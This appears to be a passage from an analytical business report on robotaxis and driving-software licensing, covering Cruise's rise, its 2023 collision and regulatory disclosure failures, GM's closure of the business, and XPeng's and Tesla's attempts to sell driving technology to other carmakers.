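| May 2018 | SoftBank's Vision Fund commits $2.25 billion and GM another $1.1 billion |
| October 2018 | Honda invests $750 million and plans to spend a further $2 billion over 12 years |
| May 2019 | Cruise raises $1.15 billion |
| January 2021 | Microsoft, Honda and other investors put in $2 billion |
| June 2021 | GM offers Cruise $5 billion of credit |
| March 2022 | GM buys SoftBank's shares for $2.1 billion and invests another $1.35 billion |

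Investors valued Cruise at $19 billion in May 2019 and $30 billion in January 2021, although it had yet to charge anyone for a driverless ride. Iyer and Alton (2019), in *The Race for Autonomous Ride-Hailing*, a report for the Clayton Christensen Institute, note that SoftBank, Honda and others had promised Cruise more than $5 billion, subject to performance targets.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, said robotaxis could become a business 700 times the size of Uber and Lyft in 2018, according to The Information. Cruise preferred to find its own passengers because Uber or Lyft would have kept part of each fare.

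GM planned to launch a taxi service in dense cities in 2019, but the same 2018 article reported that Cruise was far from ready. Its test cars mostly stayed within about 20 square miles of San Francisco and made detours around streets and junctions they couldn't handle. Employees could order a ride, but the trip might take 10 or 20 minutes longer than with a human driver. The cars sometimes slowed down or stopped for a bush at the side of the road. One person who knew the technology well thought driverless cars were probably a decade away from wide use in big cities.

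Waymo had started in the suburbs of Phoenix, where driving is easier. Cruise chose central San Francisco, which had many more people who paid for rides. Dan Ammann, then GM's president, also argued that competitors would struggle to catch up with a company that was tackling the most difficult streets. But Cruise would have to pay for more research before selling its first ride.

GM missed the 2019 target. When it bought SoftBank's shares in 2022, it took on a larger share of Cruise's losses and any future profit.

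### A taxi without a steering wheel

Cruise's early taxis were modified Chevrolet Bolts, small electric cars that GM already made. In January 2020, Cruise presented the Origin, an electric vehicle it had designed purely for driverless rides, with no steering wheel. Cruise expected each one to cost about $50,000 in mass production and to last a million miles.

A vehicle that met both targets would cost 5 cents a mile, compared with 40 cents for the $100,000 taxi in the earlier example. With everything else unchanged, the cost of a paid mile would fall from $2.08 to $1.50. But a taxi that drives 70,000 miles a year needs more than 14 years to cover a million miles, and Cruise would probably have wanted newer sensors and computers long before then. If it had retired each Origin after six years, the vehicle would have cost 12 cents a mile, and a paid mile would have cost $1.62.

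GM had the factories to build such a vehicle, but it needed an exemption from American safety standards because the Origin had no manual controls. GM and Cruise applied to NHTSA, the road safety regulator, in February 2022. A year later they were ready to start production, but NHTSA had still not granted the exemption by September 2023. GM paused production that November.

Teece had warned about owning specialised factories while designs are still changing. GM also faced unsettled rules, and Cruise had to run its paid service with converted Bolts.

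### Paid rides in San Francisco

Cruise needed one permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run cars without drivers, and another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge passengers. It opened its service to the public in February 2022 and started charging in June, at first only at certain hours and in certain parts of San Francisco. By September it had about 100 robotaxis there and said it intended to have 5,000.

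City officials complained to the CPUC in January 2023 that Cruise's cars had stopped in traffic lanes, held up public transport and driven into places where firefighters were working. But in August 2023 the CPUC voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

Cruise lost $561 million in the first quarter of 2023. At that rate, it would lose about $2.2 billion in a year, or $2.4 million for each of the 950 vehicles it recalled that autumn. Most of its $30 million in first-quarter revenue came from interest and similar sources, not from fares.

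Cruise also employed about 4,000 people full time, or just over four per vehicle. Many of them were developing the system, so this ratio overstates the staff needed for daily operations. But it leaves out the contract workers who helped keep the cars running.

Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said in 2023 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, according to CarSifu's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*. A taxi that drove 70,000 miles a year, 60% of them with paying passengers, would take in $105,000 at $2.50 a mile, the low end of the ride-hailing prices that Iyer and Alton reported in 2019. Cruise would then need about 476,000 taxis to reach $50 billion, roughly 500 times as many vehicles as it had. If competition brought fares down to $1 a mile, it would need almost 1.2 million.

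### The collision of 2 October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC.

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman walked into a crosswalk against a red light and paused in the road. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan driver fled.

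The Cruise car braked but still hit her, an impact that Cruise described as unavoidable. The car stopped, but its software wrongly concluded that something had struck the side of the car, and it was supposed to pull over after a side collision. It drove forward with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 miles an hour and dragging her about 20 feet.

According to Luu's notes on the report, Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet in this situation, so the car could have gone further. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software misidentified the resulting difference in wheel speeds as a sensor fault. Firefighters used heavy rescue equipment to free her, and she survived.

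The driving failure was the second movement, when the car pulled over after the crash. Pulling over is usually sensible, but it is dangerous if the system hasn't located the person it has just hit.

Remote assistance offered little protection. Gil West, Cruise's chief operating officer, told colleagues the next morning that the car had moved before a remote assistant connected. At 7.7 miles an hour, a car covers 20 feet in less than two seconds, so even with the time needed to speed up and stop, an assistant who was already connected would have had only a few seconds to notice the woman and intervene.

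Before the accident, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. One injury is too little evidence to estimate how often such accidents would happen. But other Cruise cars could have made the same mistake, and in November the company recalled 950 vehicles to update their software.

### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car had moved again after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. Managers discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting. Staff received the full 45-second video about half an hour later. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise's first meeting with officials.

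Cruise's leaders were worried about the news coverage. Early reports had blamed the Cruise car without mentioning the Nissan, and Cruise had put out a correction at 12:53 a.m. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the people who wrote it didn't yet know about the dragging. But they knew by 6:45 a.m., when Vogt and the head of communications discussed whether to change the statement or give journalists the full video. They decided to do neither.

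Cruise then contacted a series of public bodies. According to Luu's notes and the report itself, they learned different amounts that day.

| Public body | What Cruise showed or told it on 3 October |
|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Cruise played the video over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging |
| NHTSA | The same happened at the meeting; Cruise sent the full video that afternoon, but left the dragging out of its written report |
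| DMV and California Highway Patrol | Cruise said it played the full video, again over a poor connection, and did not mention the dragging |
| CPUC | Cruise employees said the CPUC declined an offer to see the full video |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | Cruise played the full video several times without trouble; officials noticed the dragging and asked about it |

The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for a more complete video on 10 October and received the full version three days later. DMV officials then told Cruise they didn't believe they had seen that version on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video Cruise had shown them that day.

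The lawyers concluded that Cruise had meant to let the "video speak for itself" and had expected officials to ask questions. They did not find that Cruise had deliberately misled regulators. They blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude, and criticised Cruise for thinking that a video was enough without an explanation.

Some of the evidence supports the lawyers' view that Cruise wasn't trying to hide the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day and discussed it with the police, which a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do. Some omissions also look like carelessness. For example, a paralegal filed Cruise's ten-day report to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging because nobody had told them to add it.

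Cruise's staff had discussed the dragging while preparing for the 3 October meeting with NHTSA, yet none of them mentioned it when the video froze, so carelessness is a poor explanation for their silence. Cruise's leaders deliberately left the dragging out of what they told the press.

Quinn Emanuel, which was working for both Cruise and GM, interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators. It found that Cruise largely ran itself, even though GM owned about 79% of it. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's entirely. This omission makes it hard to judge how well GM supervised Cruise.

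Luu thought most large technology companies would have behaved much the same way, and perhaps less openly. That may explain why Cruise's managers saw no need to volunteer the worst fact. But a software company can usually keep selling its product while a regulator is angry with it, whereas Cruise needed a permit to operate its driverless cars.

Cruise's managers also made a questionable safety decision. On the afternoon of 3 October, safety and engineering staff asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road. Vogt and West said no, and the service continued for another three weeks.

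### The price of losing a permit

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Within days, Cruise stopped its driverless service in the rest of the country. Vogt resigned in November. Cruise later fired nine senior executives and laid off a quarter of its workforce, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*.

The fines under discussion were small for a company of this size. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise faced a possible penalty of $1.5 million over allegations of a cover-up and had offered to pay $75,000. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had also opened investigations. A business that spends $2 billion a year spends $1.5 million in less than seven hours. Cruise lost far more paying engineers and other staff while earning almost nothing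 from fares.

Tesla could keep selling Autopilot after the fatal crash in 2016 because its customers were supposed to supervise it. Cruise had no human driver to share responsibility with, and a single state agency could close the service in the company's main city.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound" by Cruise's leaders. The disclosure failure clearly made matters worse, since it was the main subject of the DMV's complaint. But the firm did not examine whether Cruise's cars were safe, so it could not show that the DMV would have let Cruise keep operating if its leaders had been frank.

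### GM stops paying

In 2024, Cruise began driving again in several cities with a human at the wheel. GM gave it $850 million in June, enough to last into early 2025. By December, Cruise had cost GM $1.3 billion for the year and had brought in little revenue, according to Fortune (2024).

On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would no longer pay for robotaxi development. It cited growing competition among robotaxi companies and the time and money needed to expand the business. GM would combine Cruise's engineers with its own to work on driver assistance and, eventually, on driverless cars for private owners. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

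That afternoon, GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, told investors that a taxi business would need a lot more capital on top of the $10 billion GM had already invested, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*. GM had talked to possible outside investors, but he said none of the options was good enough for its shareholders. Barra told them that running a robotaxi fleet was expensive and "not our core business", as CarSifu reported.

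GM couldn't recover the $10 billion whether it continued or stopped, so it had to decide based on whether further spending would pay off. In the earlier examples, a $100,000 taxi that charged San Francisco fares of $2.30 a mile made 22 cents per paid mile, or about $9,000 a year. GM would have needed more than 200,000 of these to cover $2 billion in annual costs. A $30,000 taxi that charged $2 a mile would make about $45,000 a year, but GM would still have needed about 44,000 of them.

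Cruise therefore needed cheaper cars, far more of them and a new permit for its main city. Richard Bishop, a robotaxi industry consultant, told Fortune that Cruise could probably have built a large fleet and earned revenue from it. He thought a meaningful profit for GM was much further away and very uncertain.

### A bad model, bad execution or an impatient owner

Cruise's failure is weak evidence that an AI developer shouldn't run taxis. Cruise had hoped to spread its costs over tens of thousands of cars, but it never had that many. Much of its spending went on research, which a company that licenses its AI driver also has to pay for. Even after leaving the taxi business and merging the engineering teams, GM expected to keep spending up to $1 billion a year on the technology.

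Other companies have also got further with the same business model. Waymo was moving into new cities while Cruise was shrinking, and Pony.ai has since reported that its newest taxis cover their costs in two cities. Pony.ai still loses money overall, so the model remains unproven, but its failure at Cruise was not inevitable.

Bad execution explains more of Cruise's failure. In October 2023, a car driven by Cruise's software dragged a woman along the street, and the company lost its permits and most of its leadership because of how it handled the incident. It then lost more than a year while Waymo expanded. Earlier warnings had included the complaints from city officials and a recall of 80 vehicles after a crash in June 2022.

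But GM had already replaced Cruise's management and put its cars back on the road when it decided to close the taxi service. Cruise had also been losing more than $500 million a quarter before the collision. A better-run Cruise would have kept its permits and perhaps attracted new investors, but it would still have needed billions of dollars.

GM had that money. Its car business had a free cash flow (roughly the cash left after running costs and investment) of $14.0 billion in 2024, about seven times Cruise's annual spending (Jacobson, *Managing Transformation*, slides, 2026). In October 2026, GM announced that its board had approved $20 billion to buy back its own shares, enough to run Cruise for ten years at the old rate (GM, 2026).

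GM therefore could have kept funding Cruise but chose not to. That choice wasn't necessarily a mistake. GM was also restructuring its Chinese business and reducing its plans for electric cars in late 2024. A shareholder who wanted to bet on robotaxis could buy shares in Alphabet, which had more than $100 billion in cash as early as 2019 and could wait longer for a return.

GM's unwillingness to fund more losses is the best explanation for the closure, and the collision probably brought it forward. The failed search for investors could support any of the explanations, because outsiders may have doubted the taxi business, Cruise's ability to run it, or GM's commitment to it. As Arrow observed, buyers also find it hard to value technology that they can't fully inspect.

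Cruise's other shareholders had little say in GM's decision. Honda had planned a driverless taxi service in Japan with the Origin and had already tested a Japanese prototype. Once GM stopped funding Cruise, Honda had no supplier for that service. This fits Grossman and Hart's account of ownership, since GM owned most of Cruise and could make the decisions that its agreements with partners had left open.

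### Uber, Lyft and Argo AI

Several other large companies had already given up developing AI drivers. Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving units, while Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which they had funded together.

Uber and Lyft had millions of passengers, but in 2019 neither was consistently profitable. Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank had promised about $1.5 billion to Uber's self-driving unit, but Uber still gave it up. Argo AI closed even though two big carmakers shared its costs. Cruise had backing from a carmaker and outside investors, as well as its own ride app.

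Each owner had another main business and had to pay for years of research before an AI driver could earn much. This makes it less likely that Cruise closed only because of the collision. But these companies may also have had weaker technology than Waymo, which would have made it sensible for their owners to stop.

Uber and Lyft could stop developing self-driving cars more easily than a company that had nothing else to offer passengers, because they could keep using human drivers and later offer rides in other companies' robotaxis. The carmakers could return to working on driver assistance.

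Iyer and Alton had expected the ride-hailing companies to come out ahead, based on the business scholar Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation. According to this theory, newcomers often beat established companies by starting with a simple, cheap product at the bottom of the market, but established companies usually win when an innovation improves what they already sell. Iyer and Alton considered driverless cars the second kind of innovation because the cars would make rides cheaper and safer for Uber and Lyft to provide.

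Uber and Lyft also had the advantage of human drivers. A robotaxi that works only inside Boston can't take someone from the airport to a distant suburb, but an Uber driver can. Iyer and Alton thought passengers would keep using the app that could take them anywhere.

They therefore advised Waymo and Cruise to supply the technology and leave the customers to Uber and Lyft, much as Microsoft supplied software for other companies' computers. A developer that competed with Uber and Lyft would have to pay to attract its own customers and probably fight price wars, losing money for years. They advised Uber and Lyft to continue their own research as insurance until they could reliably buy the technology elsewhere, and then to stop, which would save them hundreds of millions of dollars.

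The advice to Uber and Lyft has held up well. Both sold their self-driving units, and Uber now relies on partners for its robotaxis. Iyer and Alton were also right to warn Cruise about years of losses.

They were less accurate about what would go wrong. GM complained about competition in the robotaxi market, not about Uber's prices or its human drivers. Cruise lost its permits because of a driving fault and its dealings with regulators, and a partnership with Uber would not have prevented either. A partner could have found passengers and perhaps paid for some cars, but Cruise would still have had to make its AI driver safe enough to license.

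Waymo followed only part of the advice. It works with Uber in some cities and runs its own app in others, so a newcomer can win passengers without relying entirely on a ride-hailing company. Iyer and Alton also expected driverless cars to be too expensive for most people to own, but the price of Tesla's Cybercab casts doubt on that.

### Cruise's engineers move to Super Cruise

GM finished absorbing Cruise in February 2025. WardsAuto reported that closing the robotaxi business had cost GM $500 million in the previous quarter. If GM saved $1 billion a year as planned, it would recover the $500 million in about six months.

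The engineers joined the work on Super Cruise, GM's Level 2 system for hands-free driving. When GM closed Cruise's taxi business, GM was already selling Super Cruise on more than 20 models, and customers were driving over 10 million miles a month with it. That monthly distance was about twice the total that Cruise's cars had driven without a human driver, though Super Cruise miles are weaker evidence of what the software can do alone because a driver supervises the system.

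GM had about 360,000 Super Cruise customers in early 2025, and Barra said around 60% of them used it regularly. GM (2025) reported that it had more than 500,000 active subscribers by October, almost twice as many as a year earlier. Barra was counting on customers to keep paying after their trials ended.

GM expected Super Cruise to bring in about $2 billion a year within five years, according to Fortune (2025). With 500,000 subscribers, each would have to pay $4,000 a year. At $99 a month, which Tesla charges for FSD, GM would need about 1.7 million subscribers. That target is much smaller than Cruise's $50 billion, but GM doesn't have to buy a car for each new customer.

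Customers also pay GM for some services in advance. In its letter to shareholders for the third quarter of 2025, GM reported almost $5 billion in deferred revenue from subscriptions, including Super Cruise and its OnStar safety and connectivity service. The total had grown 14% in three months. GM had 11 million OnStar subscribers, so Super Cruise may account for only a small part of the total.

GM now plans to let drivers take their eyes off the road as well. The feature will work on highways and will first appear in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV. Compton (2026), in *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs*, reported in October that GM would extend the plan to more vehicles. Pickups and large SUVs are among GM's most profitable products, so GM can offer the system to customers who already spend a lot on their cars.

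GM has described this as a step to Level 3. It therefore faces the handoff problem that led Google to abandon highway assistance, and Mercedes-Benz has already retreated from this part of the market. Customers will pay for the vehicles this time, but GM's software will drive while they look away.

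## 2020–2026: suppliers sell driving systems to carmakers

GM can spread the cost of Super Cruise over its own cars, but many other carmakers buy at least part of their driving technology from a supplier. The supplier doesn't have to build cars or buy taxis, but it waits years for most of its money, and its income depends on how many cars another company sells.

### From signing to the first sale

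A supply contract usually begins when a carmaker describes a feature it wants in a future model and several suppliers bid to provide it. The winner gets what the industry calls a design win, which is weaker than an order because the carmaker rarely promises to buy a fixed number of systems. A supplier that announces a design win worth $1 billion has usually multiplied its price by the carmaker's sales forecast.

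Suppose a supplier spends $60 million over three years fitting its system to one car model. The carmaker pays $20 million in development fees as the supplier reaches agreed milestones. Once production starts, the supplier charges $300 a car and keeps $200 after paying for chips and other direct costs. If the carmaker sells 100,000 cars a year, the supplier recovers the remaining $40 million after two years of production, five years after signing. If the car sells half as well, the supplier doesn't recover the money until seven years after signing, and the carmaker may have replaced the model by then.

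Adapting the system to a later model with the same electronics costs much less. If it costs $10 million, the supplier needs to sell systems for only 50,000 cars to recover the money. Suppliers therefore gain a lot from customers that use one electronic design across many models.

This supplier makes a small profit on each car, but it doesn't pay for the cars. The $100,000 robotaxi in the earlier examples made about $9,000 a year at San Francisco fares, as much as the supplier makes by selling its system in 46 cars.

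Much of the time before production goes into validation, testing whether the system works safely in that particular car. Car models differ in their brakes, steering and camera positions, so good results in one are only partial evidence about another. The carmaker also has to check that updates to the driving software don't interfere with the rest of the car. Unlike Cruise with its kit, a supplier that works with the carmaker at least hears about changes to the car in advance.

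Contracts also divide the cost of crashes and recalls. Injured people and regulators usually go to the carmaker first, and the carmaker may then try to recover its costs from the supplier. The carmaker and supplier can easily disagree about whether the software, a sensor or the brakes caused a crash. A supplier's promise to cover these costs is good only up to the amount it can pay, which puts young companies at a disadvantage. The promise matters more at Level 3, where the carmaker is responsible while the system is on.

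Suppliers and carmakers both also want the driving data. A supplier can use recordings from one carmaker's vehicles to improve the software it sells to all its customers, including that carmaker's competitors. The carmaker can limit this by sharing only certain recordings, or it can demand a lower price in return for sharing more.

### Mobileye, Nvidia, Wayve and Nuro

These four suppliers sell different amounts of the AI driver.

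| Supplier | What it sells | Customers | Reported revenue or orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye | Chips with its own driving software, including hands-free systems | Carmakers, mostly through parts suppliers | Revenue of $1.65 billion in 2024, down from $2.08 billion in 2023 |
| Nvidia | Computers for cars, with driving software as an option | Carmakers and developers of AI drivers | Automotive revenue of $1.7 billion in the year to January 2025 |
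| Wayve | Driving software that can run with different sensors and computers | Carmakers, including Nissan | Nissan plans to use it from the financial year that starts in April 2027 |
| Nuro | A Level 4 AI driver | Carmakers and ride-hailing companies | Uber announced a plan in 2025 for at least 20,000 Lucid cars over six years |

Intel bought Mobileye in 2017 for about $15.3 billion and sold some of the shares to the public in 2022. Mobileye's revenue fell by 20% in 2024, mainly because its customers had stockpiled chips and used those before ordering more.

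Nvidia, the American chip company, sells the computer on which other companies run their own driving software. Customers can also buy more of the system, as Mercedes-Benz did in 2020 when it agreed to develop driving software with Nvidia. Cars brought in only about 1.3% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, so it can wait for a slow carmaker. It risks losing successful customers that learn to design their own computers or chips. Tesla used Nvidia's computers from 2016 until it introduced Hardware 3, and XPeng used them before it designed its own chip.

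Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, sells only software. It trains one neural network to drive instead of writing separate rules for each situation, and says this makes the system easier to move between cars. Investors led by SoftBank invested $1.05 billion in the company in 2024. Nissan, a big carmaker, announced in 2025 that it would become a customer, with the first cars due about two years later.

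Nuro turned to licensing after first running its own delivery service. Two former engineers from Google's self-driving project founded it in 2016 to deliver goods, and it built small driverless vehicles with no room for people. In 2020 NHTSA gave it an exemption from some safety standards. Cruise later sought an exemption for the Origin but did not get one. Nuro delivered groceries and pizza for companies such as Kroger and Domino's, but a grocery delivery earns only a few dollars, and Nuro had to pay for the vehicle and the delivery operation as well as the AI driver.

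Nuro cut its staff in 2022 and again in 2023, when it also postponed mass production of its newest delivery vehicle. In September 2024, it said it would license its AI driver to carmakers and transport companies. Licensing let Nuro keep the part of the business it knew best while others paid for the vehicles. Its agreement with Uber and Lucid is evidence of demand, but the plan for 20,000 cars is worth much less to Nuro than having them on the road would be.

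None of these suppliers sells cars under its own brand, so a carmaker that buys from one may worry about price or quality, but it doesn't help a competitor sell more cars. XPeng and Tesla both sell their own cars, so they have to persuade other carmakers to accept the risk of helping a competitor.

### What Volkswagen bought from XPeng

Volkswagen agreed in July 2023 to buy 4.99% of XPeng for about $700 million. This payment is separate from anything Volkswagen pays XPeng for technology. XPeng's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* reports net proceeds of 5.02 billion yuan, received in December 2023. That would cover less than two quarters of XPeng's research and development at its 2026 rate of spending.

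Volkswagen and XPeng worked together on electric cars, software and electronic architecture, which is the network of computers and wiring that connects a car's functions. In August 2025, Volkswagen extended its use of XPeng's architecture in China to hybrid and petrol cars, according to Simply Wall St's *XPeng (XPEV) Is Up 20.6% After Strong Q2 and Expanded Volkswagen Partnership*. The extension should make later models cheaper to adapt. It also makes XPeng harder to replace, because Volkswagen would have to change much more than a camera and a chip.

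Their first joint model, an electric SUV called the ID.UNYX 08, went into mass production in March 2026. It uses XPeng's driving software, dashboard and entertainment system, and Turing chips. The car took 24 months from the start of the collaboration, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s Xpeng plans to offer tech solutions to foreign automakers* (2026), or 32 months if counted from the July 2023 investment. Either is quick for a new car from two companies that had not worked together before.

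Volkswagen had reason to hurry because the Chinese carmaker BYD overtook it in 2023 as the best-selling brand in China, a market Volkswagen had led for decades. Chinese buyers expected advanced software, and Volkswagen's own software division had delayed several models. China also restricts mapping by foreign companies and the export of driving data, so a system from Germany would have needed a local partner anyway.

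Bamboo Works notes that the alliance supports Volkswagen's own electric-car sales in China, not exports of XPeng's cars. XPeng was therefore helping a competitor in its home market. As in Arora and Fosfuri's account of rent dissipation, the harm to XPeng depends on how many of Volkswagen's extra sales XPeng would otherwise have made.

Probably few buyers of Volkswagens with XPeng's technology would otherwise have bought an XPeng. XPeng delivered about 429,000 cars in 2025, in a country that buys more than 20 million a year. In the third quarter of 2026, it made a gross profit of about 23,900 yuan (roughly $3,500) on each car, according to 凤凰网's *小鹏三季度收入创新高仍亏8.7亿，四季度要卖近17万辆能否兑现* (2026). If XPeng made a profit of 5,000 yuan on each Volkswagen with its technology, it would gain as long as fewer than about one in five of those cars took the place of an XPeng sale. Because XPeng has only around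 2% of the market, it can expect to take most of the benefit while other carmakers suffer most of the lost sales.

### How much of the $400 million is licensing

XPeng's revenue from "services and others" reached 2.70 billion yuan, or about $400 million, in the second quarter of 2026, up 93.9% from a year earlier. Lambert (2026), in *XPeng shops its self-driving tech to automakers*, treats this as the income XPeng aims to increase through licensing, but the category includes much more than licensing.

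XPENG (2026) gives two main reasons for the rise. The first is technical research and development for a carmaker, which paid XPeng as it reached certain milestones. XPeng's results don't name the carmaker, but its managers told investors it was Volkswagen. The second is sales of parts and accessories. In its half-year filing, XPeng links these sales to the growing number of its cars on the road, so they are mostly ordinary business with its own customers. The category has also included carbon credits, which makers of electric cars sell to carmakers that miss official targets.

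The accounts don't show how much came from Volkswagen. Revenue in this category was 1.31 billion yuan (about $193 million) higher than a year earlier. If that whole increase came from Volkswagen, a rough estimate of its share would be just under half of the $400 million. The true figure would be lower if parts explain much of the increase, and higher if Volkswagen was already paying a lot in the second quarter of 2025.

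According to its half-year filing, XPeng recorded 2.65 billion yuan of its 4.73 billion yuan in services revenue gradually over time, twice as much as a year earlier. Companies often record development work this way. If this amount included all of Volkswagen's payments, they made up at most 56% of services revenue. But it may also include services for XPeng's own drivers, and XPeng may record some milestone payments all at once.

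Volkswagen pays XPeng milestone payments for engineering work as well as royalties for using the finished technology. At this early stage the engineering work probably brought in far more, because royalties on the joint car could have started only when Volkswagen began making it in March 2026. XPeng hasn't published the royalty per car, but if it was 5,000 yuan and Volkswagen sold 20,000 of the cars in the second quarter, XPeng would have received 100 million yuan, less than 4% of its services revenue.

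The difference became clear in the next quarter.

| | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and other revenue, billion yuan | 1.39 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 2.65 |
| Gross margin on services and other revenue | 53.6% | 66.5% | 75.1% | 67.1% |
| Gross profit from services and other revenue, billion yuan | 0.75 | 1.35 | 2.03 | 1.78 |
| Share of XPeng's total gross profit | 24% | 50% | 50% | 39% |

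In the third quarter, XPeng had no Volkswagen milestone as large as the one in the second. Its services revenue hardly fell, but gross profit from services dropped by about 250 million yuan. 凤凰网 reports that carbon credits accounted for most of the growth over the previous year. Revenue alone therefore didn't show the weakness in XPeng's technology business.

The high margin excludes XPeng's research spending, which the company records separately and which came to 2.91 billion yuan in the second quarter. XPeng needed much of that research for its own cars, so selling the results again is attractive. But the gross profit from all its services would have covered only 70% of that spending, and the company lost 1.34 billion yuan that quarter.

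### The search for a second customer

XPeng set up a team in early 2026 to find other buyers for its technology, two people who knew about the plan told Reuters in September. It would offer foreign carmakers its electronic architecture, dashboard systems, Turing chips and driver assistance, and would later license technology for robotaxis and robots. One source said some possible partners had expressed interest, but neither named any.

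XPeng announced the business, called XPeng AI Engineering, the following month. According to TechNode's *XPENG opens vehicle platforms, chips and engineering tools to global partners* (2026), the business also sells batteries, electric drivetrains and complete vehicle platforms. XPeng says its partners can build their own technical skills while developing a car with it. This should appeal to a carmaker that wants help now but doesn't want to depend on XPeng forever.

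In November, 黄 (2026) reported in *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布* that a sales team was in talks with partners in China and abroad. 孙 (2026) reported in *小鹏集团三季度净亏8.7亿元，机器人明年将进门店试用* that XPeng's managers suggested the new business might make income like the milestone payments from Volkswagen more lasting. That will depend on contracts XPeng has yet to announce.

XPeng's ambitions have grown faster than its customer list. It plans to offer partners a complete robotaxi system in 2027, and expects to earn money from hardware and software sales and from a share of operating revenue. In late November, Gasgoo's *XPENG Wants a Cut of the Global Machine Economy* (2026) described a future in which XPeng would earn money whenever a German company sold a robot arm or a Japanese company delivered a crewless ship.

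XPeng will have difficulty entering the US market. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that bars connected cars from using certain software from companies linked to China, starting with the 2027 model year. This includes software for connectivity and for automated driving at Level 3 and above. A carmaker that wants one system for both Europe and America would therefore have trouble choosing XPeng.

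### Why Tesla found no buyer

Tesla has far more driving data than XPeng and has been offering its technology for longer. Musk spoke in 2021 of preliminary discussions with other carmakers. In 2023, after Ford agreed to use Tesla's chargers, he said Tesla was happy to license its driving software too, and in April 2024 he said it was in talks with one major carmaker. Lambert found in September 2026 that none of this had led to a signed licence.

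In November 2025, Musk blamed the carmakers, writing on X that he had offered them FSD and they didn't want it. When one got in touch, he said, it wanted to discuss a tiny programme five years away, with requirements that Tesla found unworkable.

Some of the carmakers' requirements sound like those in an ordinary supply contract. Carmakers plan models years ahead, try new technology on a small number of cars and expect suppliers to prove that it works in each model. Tesla had little reason to accept such terms, because a programme of 20,000 cars a year at $1,000 each would bring in $20 million a year, a tiny sum for Tesla. XPeng was losing money and had more reason to assign engineers to another company's car. But Tesla hasn't published the requirements, so we can't tell whether they were unusually harsh.

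Carmakers have said less about their reasons, though several are easy to infer. One is that they would depend on Tesla, a rival that could raise the price once their customers had come to expect FSD, or keep the best version for its own cars. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier uses price or quality to weaken customers that compete with its own product. Tesla could promise equal treatment in a contract, but it would still control whatever the contract left out.

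A carmaker that sold FSD under its own brand would also worry about liability, because its customers would hold it responsible for mistakes in software it couldn't change. They might expect the car to drive itself one day, as Tesla's customers did. After Tesla's dispute with owners of Hardware 3 cars, the carmaker would want to know who would pay if its cars needed a new computer.

Tesla's choice of sensors is a further obstacle. Its system relies on cameras, while many other developers add radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said in June 2025 that Ford considered lidar essential and preferred Waymo's approach to Tesla's. A carmaker that agreed with him would have to ask Tesla to redesign its system or accept one it considered less safe. XPeng sells its chips and electronic architecture separately, so a customer can buy part of its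 technology without accepting all of its design choices.

Tesla improves FSD with recordings from customers' cars, so it would probably want recordings from a licensee's cars too. The licensee would then be paying a competitor, helping it improve its cars, and giving it detailed knowledge of where the licensee's customers drive and when they switch the system off.

These objections also apply to XPeng, yet Volkswagen signed with it, so they can't explain Tesla's failure on their own. XPeng was a small company that needed the money and was willing to adapt its technology to Volkswagen's cars. Tesla was a much larger rival to most of the carmakers it approached. FSD also still needed a driver's supervision, so a licensee would have taken these risks for another Level 2 system, which GM and others already had.

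### Whether a carmaker can supply its rivals

XPeng has shown that a carmaker can sell driving technology to a competitor and bring a joint car into production, which is more than Tesla has achieved. But by late 2026 XPeng had one major customer for this technology. Others were reportedly interested, and with them XPeng was roughly where Tesla was in 2024, when Musk said he was talking to a large carmaker.

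Volkswagen's circumstances explain much of the success. It was losing market share in China, its own software was late, and it needed technology suited to Chinese roads and rules. It could also limit its dependence on XPeng to one region. Elsewhere, Volkswagen agreed in 2024 to invest up to $5.8 billion in Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, and in a joint venture to develop electronics and software. Volkswagen has turned to two smaller competitors for technology, but this may reflect its own situation more than a general pattern among carmakers.

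Volkswagen isn't the only foreign carmaker with falling sales in China, so XPeng could find similar customers there even if no carmaker ever wanted its software for Europe. That business would be limited to foreign carmakers struggling in China, and some of them might stop paying once they had learned enough to develop the software themselves.

Volkswagen's venture in Anhui won a licence in October 2026 to test Level 3 cars on roads in Hefei, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). If Volkswagen uses XPeng's software in a Level 3 car, the companies will have to agree on who pays if it crashes while nobody is watching the road, which may make the next stage of their work together harder than the first.

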